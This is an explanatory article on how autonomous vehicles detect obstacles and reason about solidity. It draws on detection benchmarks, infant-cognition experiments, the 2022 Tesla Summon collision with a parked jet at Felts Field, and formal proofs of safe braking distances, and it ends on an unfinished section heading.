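# Solidity reasoning and learned object detection in autonomous vehicles

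## Object detectors, world models and the idea of solidity

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Software turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of what is around the vehicle and where, and further software uses that description to steer, accelerate and brake. Much of this software is built with machine learning, in which engineers collect large numbers of examples and let an algorithm adjust a program until its output fits them, rather than writing the rules themselves. The method works well for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, of which there are millions of recorded examples, but there are very few examples of a sofa lying in the fast lane.

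A human driver who has never encountered a sofa on the road can still see that it fills the lane, that a car cannot pass through it, and that the car must therefore stop or go round. This reasoning relies on the concept of solidity, or impenetrability, which is the property by which a body excludes other bodies from the space it fills. Some researchers want to give driving systems an explicit version of this concept. Others expect a system trained on enough driving data to learn the concept, or something that serves the same function, without anyone programming it in.

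### How an object detector works

An object detector is a machine-learned program that finds objects in sensor data and labels each one with a category from its training. To create the training data, annotators draw a rectangle around each car, pedestrian or cyclist in many thousands of road images and pick its label from a fixed list. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) then produces rectangles for the same images and gives each one a score for every category on the list. The training algorithm measures how far these are from the annotators' rectangles and labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats.

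Objects outside the list get no box. Training usually treats them as background, like tarmac and sky, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *CODA*. So if a mattress appears in a training image, the algorithm penalises the network for drawing a box around it.

An unfamiliar object is one of a kind absent, or nearly absent, from the detector's training data. The detector may give such an object a low score in every category, in which case the software discards the box and reports nothing. Or the object may look enough like one of the listed categories to clear the score threshold, so that a horse-drawn cart is labeled a car. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, call detection with a fixed list of categories closed-set detection, and contrast it with open-set detection, which adds a label for "unknown".

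Li and colleagues compiled a dataset of 1,500 real road scenes from Germany, Singapore and China, with 5,937 marked objects that block the car's possible path or are about to. More than 90% of the objects belong to categories that the common training sets leave out. Most are familiar things, with traffic cones, barriers and bollards making up a large part, alongside dogs, strollers, dustbins and debris. The team tested detectors trained on three large driving datasets and measured their recall, the share of objects around which a detector drew a well-placed box, averaged over looser and stricter standards of "well-placed". The best detector reached 40.4% on its own dataset and 12.8% on the objects in these scenes. Even under the loosest standard, which required the detector's box and the true one to overlap by at least half, it found only 23.2%. The score ignored labels, so a dustbin reported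 as a pedestrian counted as found.

Unfamiliarity cannot account for all of that drop, because recall on familiar categories in the same scenes also fell, by more than 21 percentage points on average. For most of the scenes, Li and colleagues used an existing detector to filter out whatever it could already recognise, which makes the dataset hard by construction. The detectors also date from 2022 or earlier. An "unknown" label helped only a little. An open-world detector that had one reached 8.3%, compared with 6.8% for the standard detector it extends.

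### One obstacle, from sensor to brake

Suppose a wooden crate has fallen off a truck and lies in the lane 60 metres ahead.

The car's cameras record how much light of each colour arrives from each direction, but they don't measure distance. A small crate nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image, so software has to infer the distance from perspective, from motion, or by comparing two cameras. Lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses. If light travels at speed *c* and the echo comes back after time *t*, the surface is *ct*/2 away, so an echo after 400 billionths of a second puts the crate about 60 metres away. Many pulses in many directions give a cloud of points in three dimensions. Bogdoll and colleagues rate the camera as the sharpest of the three usual sensors (camera, lidar and radar) but the only one without accurate depth, and they report that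 rain makes lidar clouds sparser and noisier. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the delay of the echo to measure distance and the shift in its frequency to measure how fast the object approaches or recedes. Radar works better in rain and fog, but it separates directions coarsely, so the crate has hardly any outline.

No sensor on the car measures whether an object is solid or whether it is a crate. A lidar echo shows that something at a certain point reflected light, but exhaust and spray can do that too. It has to be inferred that a body fills the space behind the reflecting surface, though this takes fewer steps than inferring that the body is a crate.

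In a conventional system, the readings go next to the detector, which should put a box around the crate. A tracker links the boxes from successive moments, so that the system has one object with a position and a speed instead of thirty unrelated boxes a second. A prediction module estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds. The category matters here, because a pedestrian at the kerb may step out and a crate will not. The planner searches for a path and a speed that stay clear of all the predicted positions, and the controller turns the plan into steering and brake pressure. At 25 metres a second (90 km/h), a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 45 metres to stop, and each half-second of delay at any stage adds 12.5 metres. With the crate 60 metres away, the system has about 0.6 seconds to start braking.

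If the detector misses a crate in the lane, the tracker has nothing to track and the planner treats the lane as open. Some developers therefore add a parallel channel that does not depend on categories, such as occupancy networks that estimate which parts of the surrounding space are occupied.

Li and colleagues built a simple version of such a channel, though their purpose was to find candidate scenes. Their program deletes the ground points from the lidar cloud and groups neighbouring points together unless the distance jumps sharply from one to the next. This step needs no labels. On 309 scenes in which people had picked out the unusual objects by hand, the complete tool found 44.9% of the large objects and 23.8% of the medium-sized ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.7% for a standard camera detector. The tool does use learned recognition later, because lidar points alone do not show whether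 a cluster is an obstacle or a roadside building. A network trained on camera images removes the buildings and trees. Deleting the ground also deletes tin cans and small branches lying on it, which the team regarded as an advantage.

### What solidity is and is not

*Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994), a paper in developmental psychology, gives a usable definition of solidity, under which the paths of two objects cannot cross in a way that puts both in the same place at the same time. If *A(t)* is the region that body *A* fills at time *t*, and *B(t)* is the region that body *B* fills, solidity requires that *A(t)* and *B(t)* do not overlap at any *t*, though the two bodies may touch. The time index matters because a car can drive through the spot where a bus stood ten seconds ago.

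For a driving system, this becomes the solidity rule: the car must not plan a path through space that a solid body fills, or may fill when the car arrives. If *C(t)* is the region the car would fill under a candidate plan, the planner rejects the plan whenever *C(t)* overlaps *B(t)*. The test does not use the category of *B* directly, but the category can still affect the result, because the test requires a forecast of *B(t)* and knowing what *B* is improves that forecast.

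Solidity is easily confused with hardness, weight, visibility and danger. A foam mattress is soft, but it is still solid because a car's bumper never occupies the same space as the foam, which squashes or slides away. An empty cardboard box has almost no weight, yet it excludes the car from its space as strictly as a concrete block does. Solid objects can be nearly invisible, as a clean glass door is, and a plainly visible shadow on the road excludes nothing. An open manhole can wreck a wheel precisely because nothing solid fills it.

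Solidity alone also isn't enough to predict what will happen on contact. The object or the car may move or break. To distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block, a system needs to know about weight and strength, or at least what boxes are usually like.

### Two things called a world model

People in the field describe both the explicit approach and the learned one as giving the machine a "world model". Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, from 2025, defines a world model as an internal representation of the environment that an AI system uses to try out decisions before acting on them. The article traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. It adds that researchers agree on little beyond this definition, and that they disagree about what the model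 should contain and whether it should be innate or learned.

A conceptual world model represents the surroundings explicitly in general terms (body, place, motion, support), and a system draws conclusions from it by rules. Given the sofa, it would contain something like: there is a body *b* at place *p*; *b* is not moving; the planned path crosses *p*; therefore the plan fails. An engineer can read these steps and find any that are wrong. A learned world model is a neural network trained to predict how a scene will change. It might take the last few seconds of video and a planned steering command, and predict the next few seconds of video. Whatever physical knowledge it has is in its weights, which contain no explicit statement that bodies are solid. Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether it treats them as solid, for instance by checking how it responds to footage of impossible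 events.

Handcrafted and learned world models have both failed in some settings. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU used a handcrafted model to answer questions about blocks on a tabletop, but according to Quanta Magazine, models of that sort did not scale up to messier settings. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Learned systems scale, but what they learn can be patchy. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect driving directions in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed, which suggests that it had no consistent street map to reroute on. This result from one language model does not settle what a network trained on driving video learns, but it does show why good performance on ordinary cases is weak evidence of an underlying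 model.

### Naive physics

Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist then at the University of Essex, proposed the most ambitious plan for a conceptual world model in his 1979 "Naive Physics Manifesto". He wanted to write down what ordinary people know about the everyday physical world in a formal language such as first-order logic. The theory had to cover the whole range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail within one framework. It also had to contain many facts about each concept, because a concept like "support" or "inside" gets its meaning from its links to others. Hayes wanted most of the theory to exist before anyone considered the programs that would use it.

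In this style, solidity takes one line: the places of two distinct bodies never overlap. Ernest Davis of New York University later developed a logic for the physics of solid objects. His *A Framework for Qualitative Reasoning About Solid Objects* argues that solving differential equations is a poor way to predict what solid objects will do, since their behaviour over a long period can be much simpler than their behaviour from instant to instant. The bounces of a marble dropped into a bowl are hard to compute, but anyone can say where it ends up. One can state such a problem in Davis's logic and deduce the answer without the equations.

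Hayes had imagined a committee whose members would each formalise one cluster of concepts, but it never met, and only a handful of researchers did the kind of work he described. Writing axioms for string, dough and water was slow, and the results had gaps and unintended consequences. A driving system could get by with a much smaller set of axioms, perhaps covering little more than body, place, motion and solidity. The difficulty for the car is getting from pixels and laser echoes to "there is a body at this place", which the logic takes as its starting point.

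### What infants expect of solid bodies

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants interpret what they see using a few principles: objects hold together as they move (cohesion), travel on connected paths without vanishing (continuity), and do not pass through one another (solidity). If she is right, people do not need years of examples to work out that objects are solid.

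The best-known test comes from *Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992). Four-month-old infants watched an object fall behind a screen, which the experimenter then removed to show the object on the floor of a small stage. The experimenter repeated this until the infants lost interest, then added a shelf above the floor and put the screen back, and the object fell again. On some trials, the object was then shown resting on the shelf, a position that was new to the infants but possible. On others, it was on the floor below, a familiar position that it could have reached only by passing through the shelf. The infants looked longer at the impossible outcome, although a preference for novelty would have made them look longer at the object on the shelf. A control group saw the same final displays after possible events, which let the experimenters rule out a preference for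 one of the displays. In a companion experiment, infants of the same age looked no longer at an object that had stopped in mid-air than at one on a surface, so whatever they grasped about solidity did not extend to gravity.

Where children look does not establish what they know, however. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, found that much older children fail when they have to act. They showed two-year-olds a ball falling to the stage floor three times, then added a shelf with one cup on it and another cup below, dropped the ball behind a screen, and let the child fetch it. Only 12 of 30 reached for the cup on the shelf. When children had to guess, with no fall to go by, 25 of 30 chose the upper cup, so a preference for the lower cup does not explain the failure. Most of the two-year-olds searched where they had seen the ball land before, as if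 the shelf made no difference. At two and a half, 14 of 15 children correctly chose the upper cup.

If infants have the principle of solidity at four months, it is odd that two-year-olds cannot use it to find a ball. Defenders of Spelke's view can answer that searching also takes planning and self-control. There is also some evidence that apparent violations of physical rules affect what younger infants do. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* describes an experiment by Stahl and Feigenson in which 11-month-olds explored an object more after it had seemed to break a rule such as solidity. Researchers still dispute what drives the longer looking. On either view, a mind or a machine can register that something impossible has happened without using the principle to choose what to do.

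*Helping machines perceive some laws of physics* (Matheson, 2019) describes ADEPT, a program that Spelke and researchers at MIT built in 2019 from the infant findings. One module extracts the rough shape, position and velocity of every object from each video frame. A physics engine, of the kind used in computer games, then produces a range of predictions for the next frame, and the program's "surprise" signal is higher the less probable the actual frame is under those predictions. The type of object does not affect the predictions. Sixty adults rated their own surprise at 64 videos, some with objects that vanished or passed through one another, and ADEPT's signal closely matched their ratings. Neural networks of the time that had no explicit objects did much worse, though *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022) later applied the same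 kind of test to a learned model. ADEPT worked on simulated scenes, so it did not have to distinguish a crate from a cloud of spray in a faint cluster of laser echoes.

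## The parked jet at Felts Field: the argument from solidity

In April 2022, a Reddit user posted security-camera footage of a driverless Tesla Model Y rolling slowly across an airfield and into a parked Cirrus Vision Jet, a small private aircraft. The car went under the tail, so its windshield and roof hit the jet, according to a Motor Trend report quoted in Boing Boing's *somebody summoned their tesla at an airport and it crashed* (2022). *Tesla Hits Parked Jet, Spins It Around* (Hope, 2022) describes the car continuing at low speed after the impact and turning the jet round. AVweb, an aviation news site, puts the turn at about 90 degrees.

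The other details are less certain because most come from the person who posted the video. NDTV's *Viral Video* (2022) cites that user for the location, a Cirrus event at Felts Field in Spokane, Washington, and for the claim that the owner had called the car with Tesla's Smart Summon feature. The owner was reportedly inside a nearby hangar. AI Incident Database's *Incident 178* gives the date as 21 April, but the video went online that day, so the collision may have happened earlier. According to one press report in the database, neither Tesla nor Cirrus had commented.

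According to *Smart Summon*, a section of Tesla's Model Y owner's manual, the user holds down a button in a phone app while the car drives itself up to 20 metres, with the phone no more than 6 metres away. The car stops when the user lets go or when something blocks its path. Tesla told owners to keep the car in view at all times and to use the feature only in private car parks and driveways. An owner inside a hangar could hardly have kept the car in view, and Hope suggests operator error as perhaps the most obvious explanation. That would explain why nobody intervened, but not why a car that should stop for obstacles did not stop for a jet.

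No agency seems to have published a finding on the cause. In January 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Summon crashes. The opening notice, *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), lists 12 complaints about the original Smart Summon but does not mention the jet. Tesla had reported no Summon crashes to the agency under an order that covers publicly accessible roads, but that order may well not apply to a collision on an airfield.

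So the jet case does not prove that the car lacked a concept of solidity. It still illustrates the argument well, because a system with the right evidence could have stopped without knowing what a jet is.

### From a filled region to a stop

Let *R* be the region that the jet's tail fills. The argument runs:

1. The sensors show that something fills *R*.
2. Whatever fills *R* is probably solid.
3. The car is solid.
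4. Two solid bodies cannot be in the same place at the same time.
5. The planned path takes the car through *R* while the thing is still there.
6. Therefore the car should stop, or take another path.

Premises 3 and 4 hold on every trip, so an engineer can write them into the program once. Premise 5 is mostly geometry, since the planner already has the car's dimensions and intended path. It must also predict that the object will stay where it is, which is easy for a parked aircraft. Premises 1 and 2 need fresh evidence every time, and premise 2 includes the word "probably" because of exceptions such as exhaust and spray.

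The step from 5 to 6 also depends on an unstated premise, that contact is worse than waiting. Solidity rules out the car and the jet overlapping, and at Felts Field they never did overlap, because the tail swung away as the car pushed. The first five premises strictly imply only that the car stops, the other body moves, or one of them breaks, so the system needs this further premise to conclude that the car should stop. At walking pace in a car park the premise is nearly always true, since an unnecessary stop delays the car by a few seconds. It is less obvious on a motorway, where hard braking has its own dangers and the car needs a long distance to stop.

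A real system would attach probabilities to the uncertain premises. As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that something fills *R*, a 95% chance that it is solid if so, and a 99% chance that such a body will still be in the way when the car arrives. The chance of contact is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 85%. This product can never be larger than its smallest factor. If the sensor data indicate only a 1% chance that *R* is filled, the system will put the chance of contact below 1%, however good its theory of solid bodies is.

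None of the premises mentions a category of object, so the same argument applies to a grand piano, a haystack or a shipping container. An argument based on an object detector starts with "that is an aeroplane", and needs a different first premise, trained separately, for a piano or a haystack. Recognition can still help, because a system that identifies an aeroplane can be almost certain of premise 2, and one that identifies a plume of steam can drop it.

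People make this kind of judgement even when they cannot name the object. When annotators labelled the unusual road objects that Li and colleagues had collected, they filed those they could not recognise or classify under "misc". They could still tell that something was in the car's way, or about to be.

### How often something new turns up

The argument would matter less if developers could complete the list of categories, but uneven road data make this hard. *nuScenes*, a widely used driving dataset, contains 493,322 cars and 11,859 bicycles, according to *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025). That is about 42 cars for every bicycle, even though bicycles are common. In Li and colleagues' own collection, a few kinds of object appear hundreds of times and many appear only a handful of times. Their 34 classes include phone booths, wheelchairs and sentry boxes,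 but no aircraft.

The Good–Turing estimate shows roughly how incomplete such a list is. If *N* is the number of objects seen so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the chance that the next object is of a new kind is about *N*₁/*N*. Suppose annotators have labelled 10,000 objects and 40 kinds appear only once. The estimate is then 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

We can see why this works by removing each object in turn and checking whether its kind still appears among the other 9,999. For exactly 40 of the 10,000 objects it does not, because each is the only one of its kind. If the next object comes from the same source as the rest, it is in the same position as a removed object, so its chance of being of a new kind is about 40 in 10,000. On average, the estimate is slightly high, but by no more than 1/*N*, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

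At a rate of 0.4%, a car that passes 1,000 objects a day would meet about four from outside the list, though most would not be in its path. More labelling lowers the rate slowly. In a second batch of 10,000 objects, some of the 40 kinds seen only once turn up again and leave the count, while new kinds join it. If 60 kinds then appear once among 20,000 objects, the estimate is 0.3%, so doubling the labelling has lowered it by only a quarter.

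The estimate assumes that future objects come from the same source as past ones. Data from car parks would be a poor guide to an airfield, and moving to a new place usually raises the true rate. The result also depends on how finely the annotators divide objects into kinds. The formula counts a new kind of litter and a private jet equally, so it measures unfamiliarity rather than danger.

### Marcus's case for reasoning

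Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks that no amount of data will close this gap. His open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, published a few weeks after the video appeared, uses the jet as an example. He argues that deep learning handles ordinary situations well, with huge amounts of data to learn from, but that this gives a misleading impression of progress because there is very little data on rare events. People cope with rare events by reasoning from incomplete information, whereas Tesla's software, as far as he knew, did something closer to looking up stored examples. *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, which he wrote in 2023 after a driverless car got stuck in concrete, adds that nobody can list all the odd things that happen on roads.

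Marcus's alternative is close to the argument from solidity. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he says a car's decision about a tractor trailer should follow from a general rule, "don't run into big things", rather than depend on whether the car has seen one lying at that angle before. He quotes Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, on a crash involving an overturned double trailer. Koopman argued that the system had no training pictures of such a thing, while a person would have said that something big was in the middle of the road.

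Marcus takes the model for this from grammar. English speakers can form the past tense of a verb they have never heard by adding *-ed*, no matter how little it resembles the verbs they know. Irregular pairs like *sing* and *sang* have no such rule, so speakers rely on memory and similarity. In the 1990s he and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the mind uses both methods. In the argument from solidity, *R* corresponds to the verb stem, because it can stand for any filled region. Marcus wants developers to keep deep learning as one tool among several, alongside explicit models of a situation. His *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* describes the simplest such model as a record of an individual object and its properties. A car could keep such a record for the jet's tail and leave the label blank.

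He is right that a general rule covers cases that a list of examples misses. He also claims that neural networks have no good way of acquiring sufficiently general abstractions. That is an empirical claim, which goes back to experiments he did with small three-layer networks in the 1990s, and the jet incident does little to support it. Nobody has shown that the car failed to stop because jets were unfamiliar to it, and a car can't apply the rule "don't run into big things" to an object it hasn't detected.

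### Detectors without a fixed list

Developers of learned systems can reply that the fixed list is already out of date. An open-vocabulary detector takes a written phrase along with the image. It has learned from many pictures paired with text to turn image regions and phrases into lists of numbers, which are similar when the phrase describes the region. A user can type "aeroplane" or "haystack" and get boxes around matching regions without further training.

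These detectors cover far more kinds of object than the ones in older driving systems. LVIS, a common test, has 1,203 categories, according to *YOLO-UniOW* (2024). *CODE* (2026) reports an average precision of 32.0 on LVIS's rare categories. This score, out of 100, rises with objects found and falls with false boxes. On a separate test of objects outside the known categories, CODE found 86.0% of them, compared with 24.6% for an earlier method. However, both tests use general photographs, and a parked car in one of these is easier to detect than a dark tyre on wet tarmac.

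There is less evidence from roads. *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a review, reports that Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, achieved an average precision of 48.3 on RoadObstacle21, a test of unexpected objects on roads, well ahead of a standard detector. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a harder test, using street scenes to which an image generator had added strange objects. Grounding DINO found some of them and missed others. The prompt, "object on the street", did not name a kind of object. A detector used this way supplies evidence for premise 1, so it contributes to the argument from solidity as much as it competes with it.

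Vision-language models can also answer questions about an image in ordinary sentences. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes an early trial of OpenAI's GPT-4V on a real driving clip with an aeroplane in it. The model identified the aeroplane and gave suitable advice for getting round it, which is roughly what was needed at Felts Field.

A larger test, CODA-LM, builds on the road scenes from Li and colleagues. *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025) describes a set of about 10,000 images, for which a model must describe the whole scene, explain the unusual object, and suggest what the driver should do. Another language model grades the answers. *RAC3* (2024) reports an overall score of 59.02 for GPT-4V, which did worst on explaining the unusual object, at 56.26. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* reports that a later system reached 83% on perception and 74% on driving suggestions.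 *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024), which introduced the test, concluded that the field was still far from a fully intelligent driving agent. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and current models would very probably score higher.

Vision-language models seem worse at anticipating hazards than at naming objects. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested such models on road scenes from Bangladesh and found them all poor at anticipating latent risks. A car does not need that skill to avoid a parked jet in plain view.

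### Recognising a hazard and driving into it anyway

Some newer driving systems build directly on these models. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to output a path for the car, and a world-action model is a video generator trained further to do the same. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested whether six such systems react to an obstacle. They digitally inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, at a point the front bumper would reach in half a second to two seconds. Apart from the object and its shadow, the images were unchanged, so any difference between the plans before and after must come from the inserted object. An ordinary detector found these objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

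Most of the planned paths continued into the object. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, and 62% of those plans were still unsafe. In about a third of cases, inserting a crossing pedestrian shifted AutoVLA's planned path by less than 5 centimetres on average. Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor generate written reasoning before they plan. In the great majority of the pedestrian scenes, this reasoning included slowing down or stopping for the pedestrian, but the path that followed usually did not include enough braking. Developmental psychologists found the same gap between infants who stare at an impossible event and two-year-olds who reach for the wrong cup.

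Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied the gap between recognition and braking in Alpamayo 1.5. Supplying the missing constraint while the model generated its path, without retraining the path generator, cut the rate at which the car's footprint intruded on the hazard from 58.1% to 14.5%. When the car could replan as it drove, the collisions stopped. This is the kind of fix Marcus would expect, since an explicit external constraint turned recognition into braking.

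But a second fix from Theodoridis and colleagues used only more training. They trained a model called ReCogDrive for just 276 more steps on edited scenes, with braking paths as the target. To stop it from learning to brake at anything that looked pasted in, they mixed in scenes with the same objects beside the path. Before this training, seeing the obstacle raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 41.4 points afterwards. With inserted standing animals, which the extra training had not included, the gain rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. On unedited images of real stopped vehicles, with only the car's own reported speed altered, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

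This result counts against the claim that networks cannot learn a rule more general than their examples. The training changed only the part of the model that produces the path, so the visual part must already have held some information about whether the way was clear. But the visual part had almost certainly been trained on images of animals earlier, so the experiment tests whether the model brakes for new kinds of object, not whether it perceives them. The gain for animals was also about a third smaller than for the kinds in the training scenes. The team scored single four-second plans, not whole drives, so a model that reacts a moment later could do better than these figures suggest.

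### Whether the car had any evidence of the tail

Everything so far assumes that the car at Felts Field had data indicating something in *R*. AVweb reported speculation on Tesla forums that the cars' collision-avoidance sensors do not reach high enough to detect a tail four feet (1.2 metres) above the ground. If that is correct, premise 1 was missing, and even a system that reasoned perfectly about solidity would have had no more reason to stop than on an empty runway.

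The geometry fits: a Model Y is about 1.6 metres tall, so a tail 1.2 metres off the ground would hit roughly the top 40 centimetres of the car while the bumper passed underneath. The overhang also makes premise 5 harder to apply than it looks. A flat map that records only which patches of ground are occupied would show the tarmac under the tail as free. But the planner cannot treat everything overhead as an obstacle, because cars have to pass under signs and garage ceilings. It has to distinguish a tail at 1.2 metres from a beam at 2 metres.

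Tesla's warning is also about height. According to the manual, Smart Summon may not stop for all objects, especially very low ones such as some kerbs "or very high objects such as a shelf". A shelf is an ordinary object that is difficult because of its position. The available copy of the manual is undated, so this wording may have been written after the crash.

The forum explanation is incomplete, because another edition of Tesla's manual states that the feature depends on cameras as well as ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance by the echo of sound pulses. The ultrasonic sensors are in the bumpers, but a Model Y also has cameras behind the top of its windshield, which should have had the tail in view as the car approached. If they did, the failure came later, in the step from pixels to a filled region. An occupancy network might have supplied premise 1 from the same images. The video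 does not show whether the car lacked the data or failed to interpret it.

After contact, the car had another possible source of evidence. A car pushing a jet accelerates less than its motors should make it, which is a sign of an object ahead whatever the cameras record. The manual lists being "blocked by an obstacle" among the events that cancel a Summon session. This safeguard had no effect, possibly because the jet turned on its wheels and did not hold the car in place.

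Crashes with the successor feature, Actually Smart Summon, also involved familiar objects. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), which closed the investigation, counts 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, out of millions of sessions. The cars most often hit parking gates, short bollards and adjacent parked vehicles, and cars are the most common object in driving data. The agency does not separate failures to detect an object from failures to respond to it, but in two of the crashes, snow had partly or fully covered the forward cameras and the software did not detect the blockage. Tesla released updates to detect blocked cameras, then added an occupancy network in February 2025 and object detections from a separate neural network that November.

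## A proof of safe braking that names no kind of obstacle

To act on the argument from solidity, a car has to start braking early enough. At the walking pace of the Felts Field crash, about a metre would have been enough, but at main-road speeds a car needs tens of metres. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) derived such distances for wheeled vehicles and proved that a robot that keeps to them never drives into an obstacle. Their theorems describe an obstacle by its position and, if it can move, its top speed, but not by its category.

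A proof of this kind covers every situation that a mathematical model of the robot allows, usually infinitely many, while a test covers only the situations somebody tried. But the proof can't show that the model matches the real vehicle.

### A program and a moving body in one formula

Software makes decisions at separate moments, and the vehicle moves continuously in between. A program can do exactly what its programmer intended and still cause a crash, because the vehicle needs more room to stop than the programmer assumed. The proof therefore has to cover the program and the motion together. The team used differential dynamic logic, a formal language that André Platzer, one of its members, developed. In this language a program can contain differential equations alongside ordinary commands. Their model is a loop with three steps:

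1. The obstacle takes on any velocity up to a maximum *V*, in any direction.
2. The controller receives the obstacle's position and chooses an action. It may always brake fully, and if the robot is standing still it may stay there. It may accelerate along a new curve only if the obstacle is far enough away.
3. The robot and the obstacle move as the differential equations prescribe for at most *ε* seconds, and then the controller must run again.

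The model leaves many of these choices open, so the proof has to hold for every possible choice. For example, the obstacle can be anywhere, so the result applies equally to a crate and a jet. It also applies to any control program that makes only permitted decisions.

The claim to be proved, *start* → [*program*] *safe*, means that if the start condition is true, every possible run of the program leads only to states in which the safety condition is true. In the simplest theorem, the robot starts at rest some distance from the obstacle, and the safety condition is that the distance between them stays above zero. This is slightly stricter than the solidity rule, which lets bodies touch. The model treats the robot as a point and enlarges the obstacles to compensate. The obstacle's position is the nearest point on its edge, which a lidar or radar point cloud can supply, so a false echo from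 spray would restrict the robot just as a crate would.

A computer cannot try infinitely many runs, so the proof tool, KeYmaera X, uses induction. It needs an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass through the loop. The tool checks that the invariant is true at the start, that one pass through the loop cannot make it false, and that it rules out a collision. To do this, it breaks the program into smaller and smaller pieces until only inequalities between real numbers remain, which an algorithm can decide. For the theorem about still obstacles, the team wrote a 12-line proof script, which KeYmaera X expanded into 30,355 steps and checked in 89 seconds.

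### Where the safe distance comes from

The invariant for a stationary obstacle is that the robot could stop in time if it braked now. A robot that brakes from speed *s* at a constant rate *b* takes *s*/*b* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *s*/2, so it travels a distance of *s*²/(2*b*). If *d* is the distance to the obstacle, the invariant is *d* > *s*²/(2*b*).

The loop preserves it because the spare distance, *d* − *s*²/2*b*, stays constant during braking. The distance *d* shrinks at *s* metres per second, and the braking distance *s*²/2*b* shrinks at the same rate because the speed falls by *b* each second. The robot therefore comes to rest with the spare distance still left.

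If the robot carries on at constant speed instead, the braking distance stays the same while *d* shrinks, so the robot uses up *s* metres of spare distance every second. It may have to wait up to *ε* seconds before it can decide again. Carrying on is therefore safe only if

*d* > *sε* + *s*²/2*b*.

The first term is the reaction distance and the second is the braking distance. For a car at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) that starts braking at 6 metres per second squared after 0.5 seconds, the total is 10 + 400/12, or about 43 metres.

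The published formula also allows for a robot that accelerates until it reacts. If the car speeds up at 2 metres per second squared during that half-second, it travels slightly further before braking and then brakes from 21 metres a second, which takes the total to 47 metres. The team based their controller on the dynamic window algorithm, a 1997 method whose rule for safe speeds included the braking distance but left out the distance travelled during the reaction time, which is 10 metres for the example car. Attempting a proof exposes such an omission, because the invariant fails during the half-second before the brakes come on.

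If the obstacle can move, the worst case is that it heads straight for the car at its top speed *V* until the car has stopped. That takes *ε* + *s*/*b* seconds, so the condition becomes

*d* > *sε* + *s*²/2*b* + *V*(*ε* + *s*/*b*).

For an obstacle approaching at 2 metres a second, the last term is 2 × 3.83, or 7.7 metres, and the total is about 51 metres. The full proof also covers vehicles driving along curves. To simplify the arithmetic, the team drew a square around the robot instead of a circle, so an obstacle off to one corner may have to be up to 41% further away than necessary.

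### Never hitting, and never hitting while moving

Mitsch and colleagues proved that the robot never hits stationary obstacles, a property they call static safety. No robot can guarantee this when obstacles move, because something can always run into it while it is parked. For moving obstacles they therefore proved passive safety, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving. The car in the example stops in time at 51 metres, but if the obstacle keeps coming, it hits the stationary car without contradicting the theorem.

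A passively safe robot could still stop right in front of a cyclist who has no room to brake. A stronger property, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave enough room. If the cyclist is riding at 2 metres per second, takes a second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, they cover 2 metres while reacting and 1 while braking. The extra 3 metres bring the total to 54. The proof must also show that the cyclist can stop within those 3 metres. This theorem needs more assumptions, because the robot must be given the obstacle's slowest reaction and weakest braking as well as its top speed.

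A robot that never moves satisfies all of these properties, so the team also proved that a robot following the rules can reach a goal, and that it can cross a junction as long as the other vehicle does not stop in the middle. Even so, the rules can be very restrictive. They limit an indoor robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared to 0.61 metres per second when it passes through a doorway with stationary obstacles 25 centimetres away. If the obstacles might move at 1 metre per second, the limit drops to 0.12 metres per second.

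The same thing happens on a street. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres to the side of the example car's path and might step towards it at 2 metres a second. The team's most permissive rule, which checks whether the pedestrian could reach the path before the car stops, limits the car to 3 metres a second, or 11 km/h. Human drivers pass pedestrians much faster because they assume people on the pavement will mostly stay there.

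### When an assumption is false

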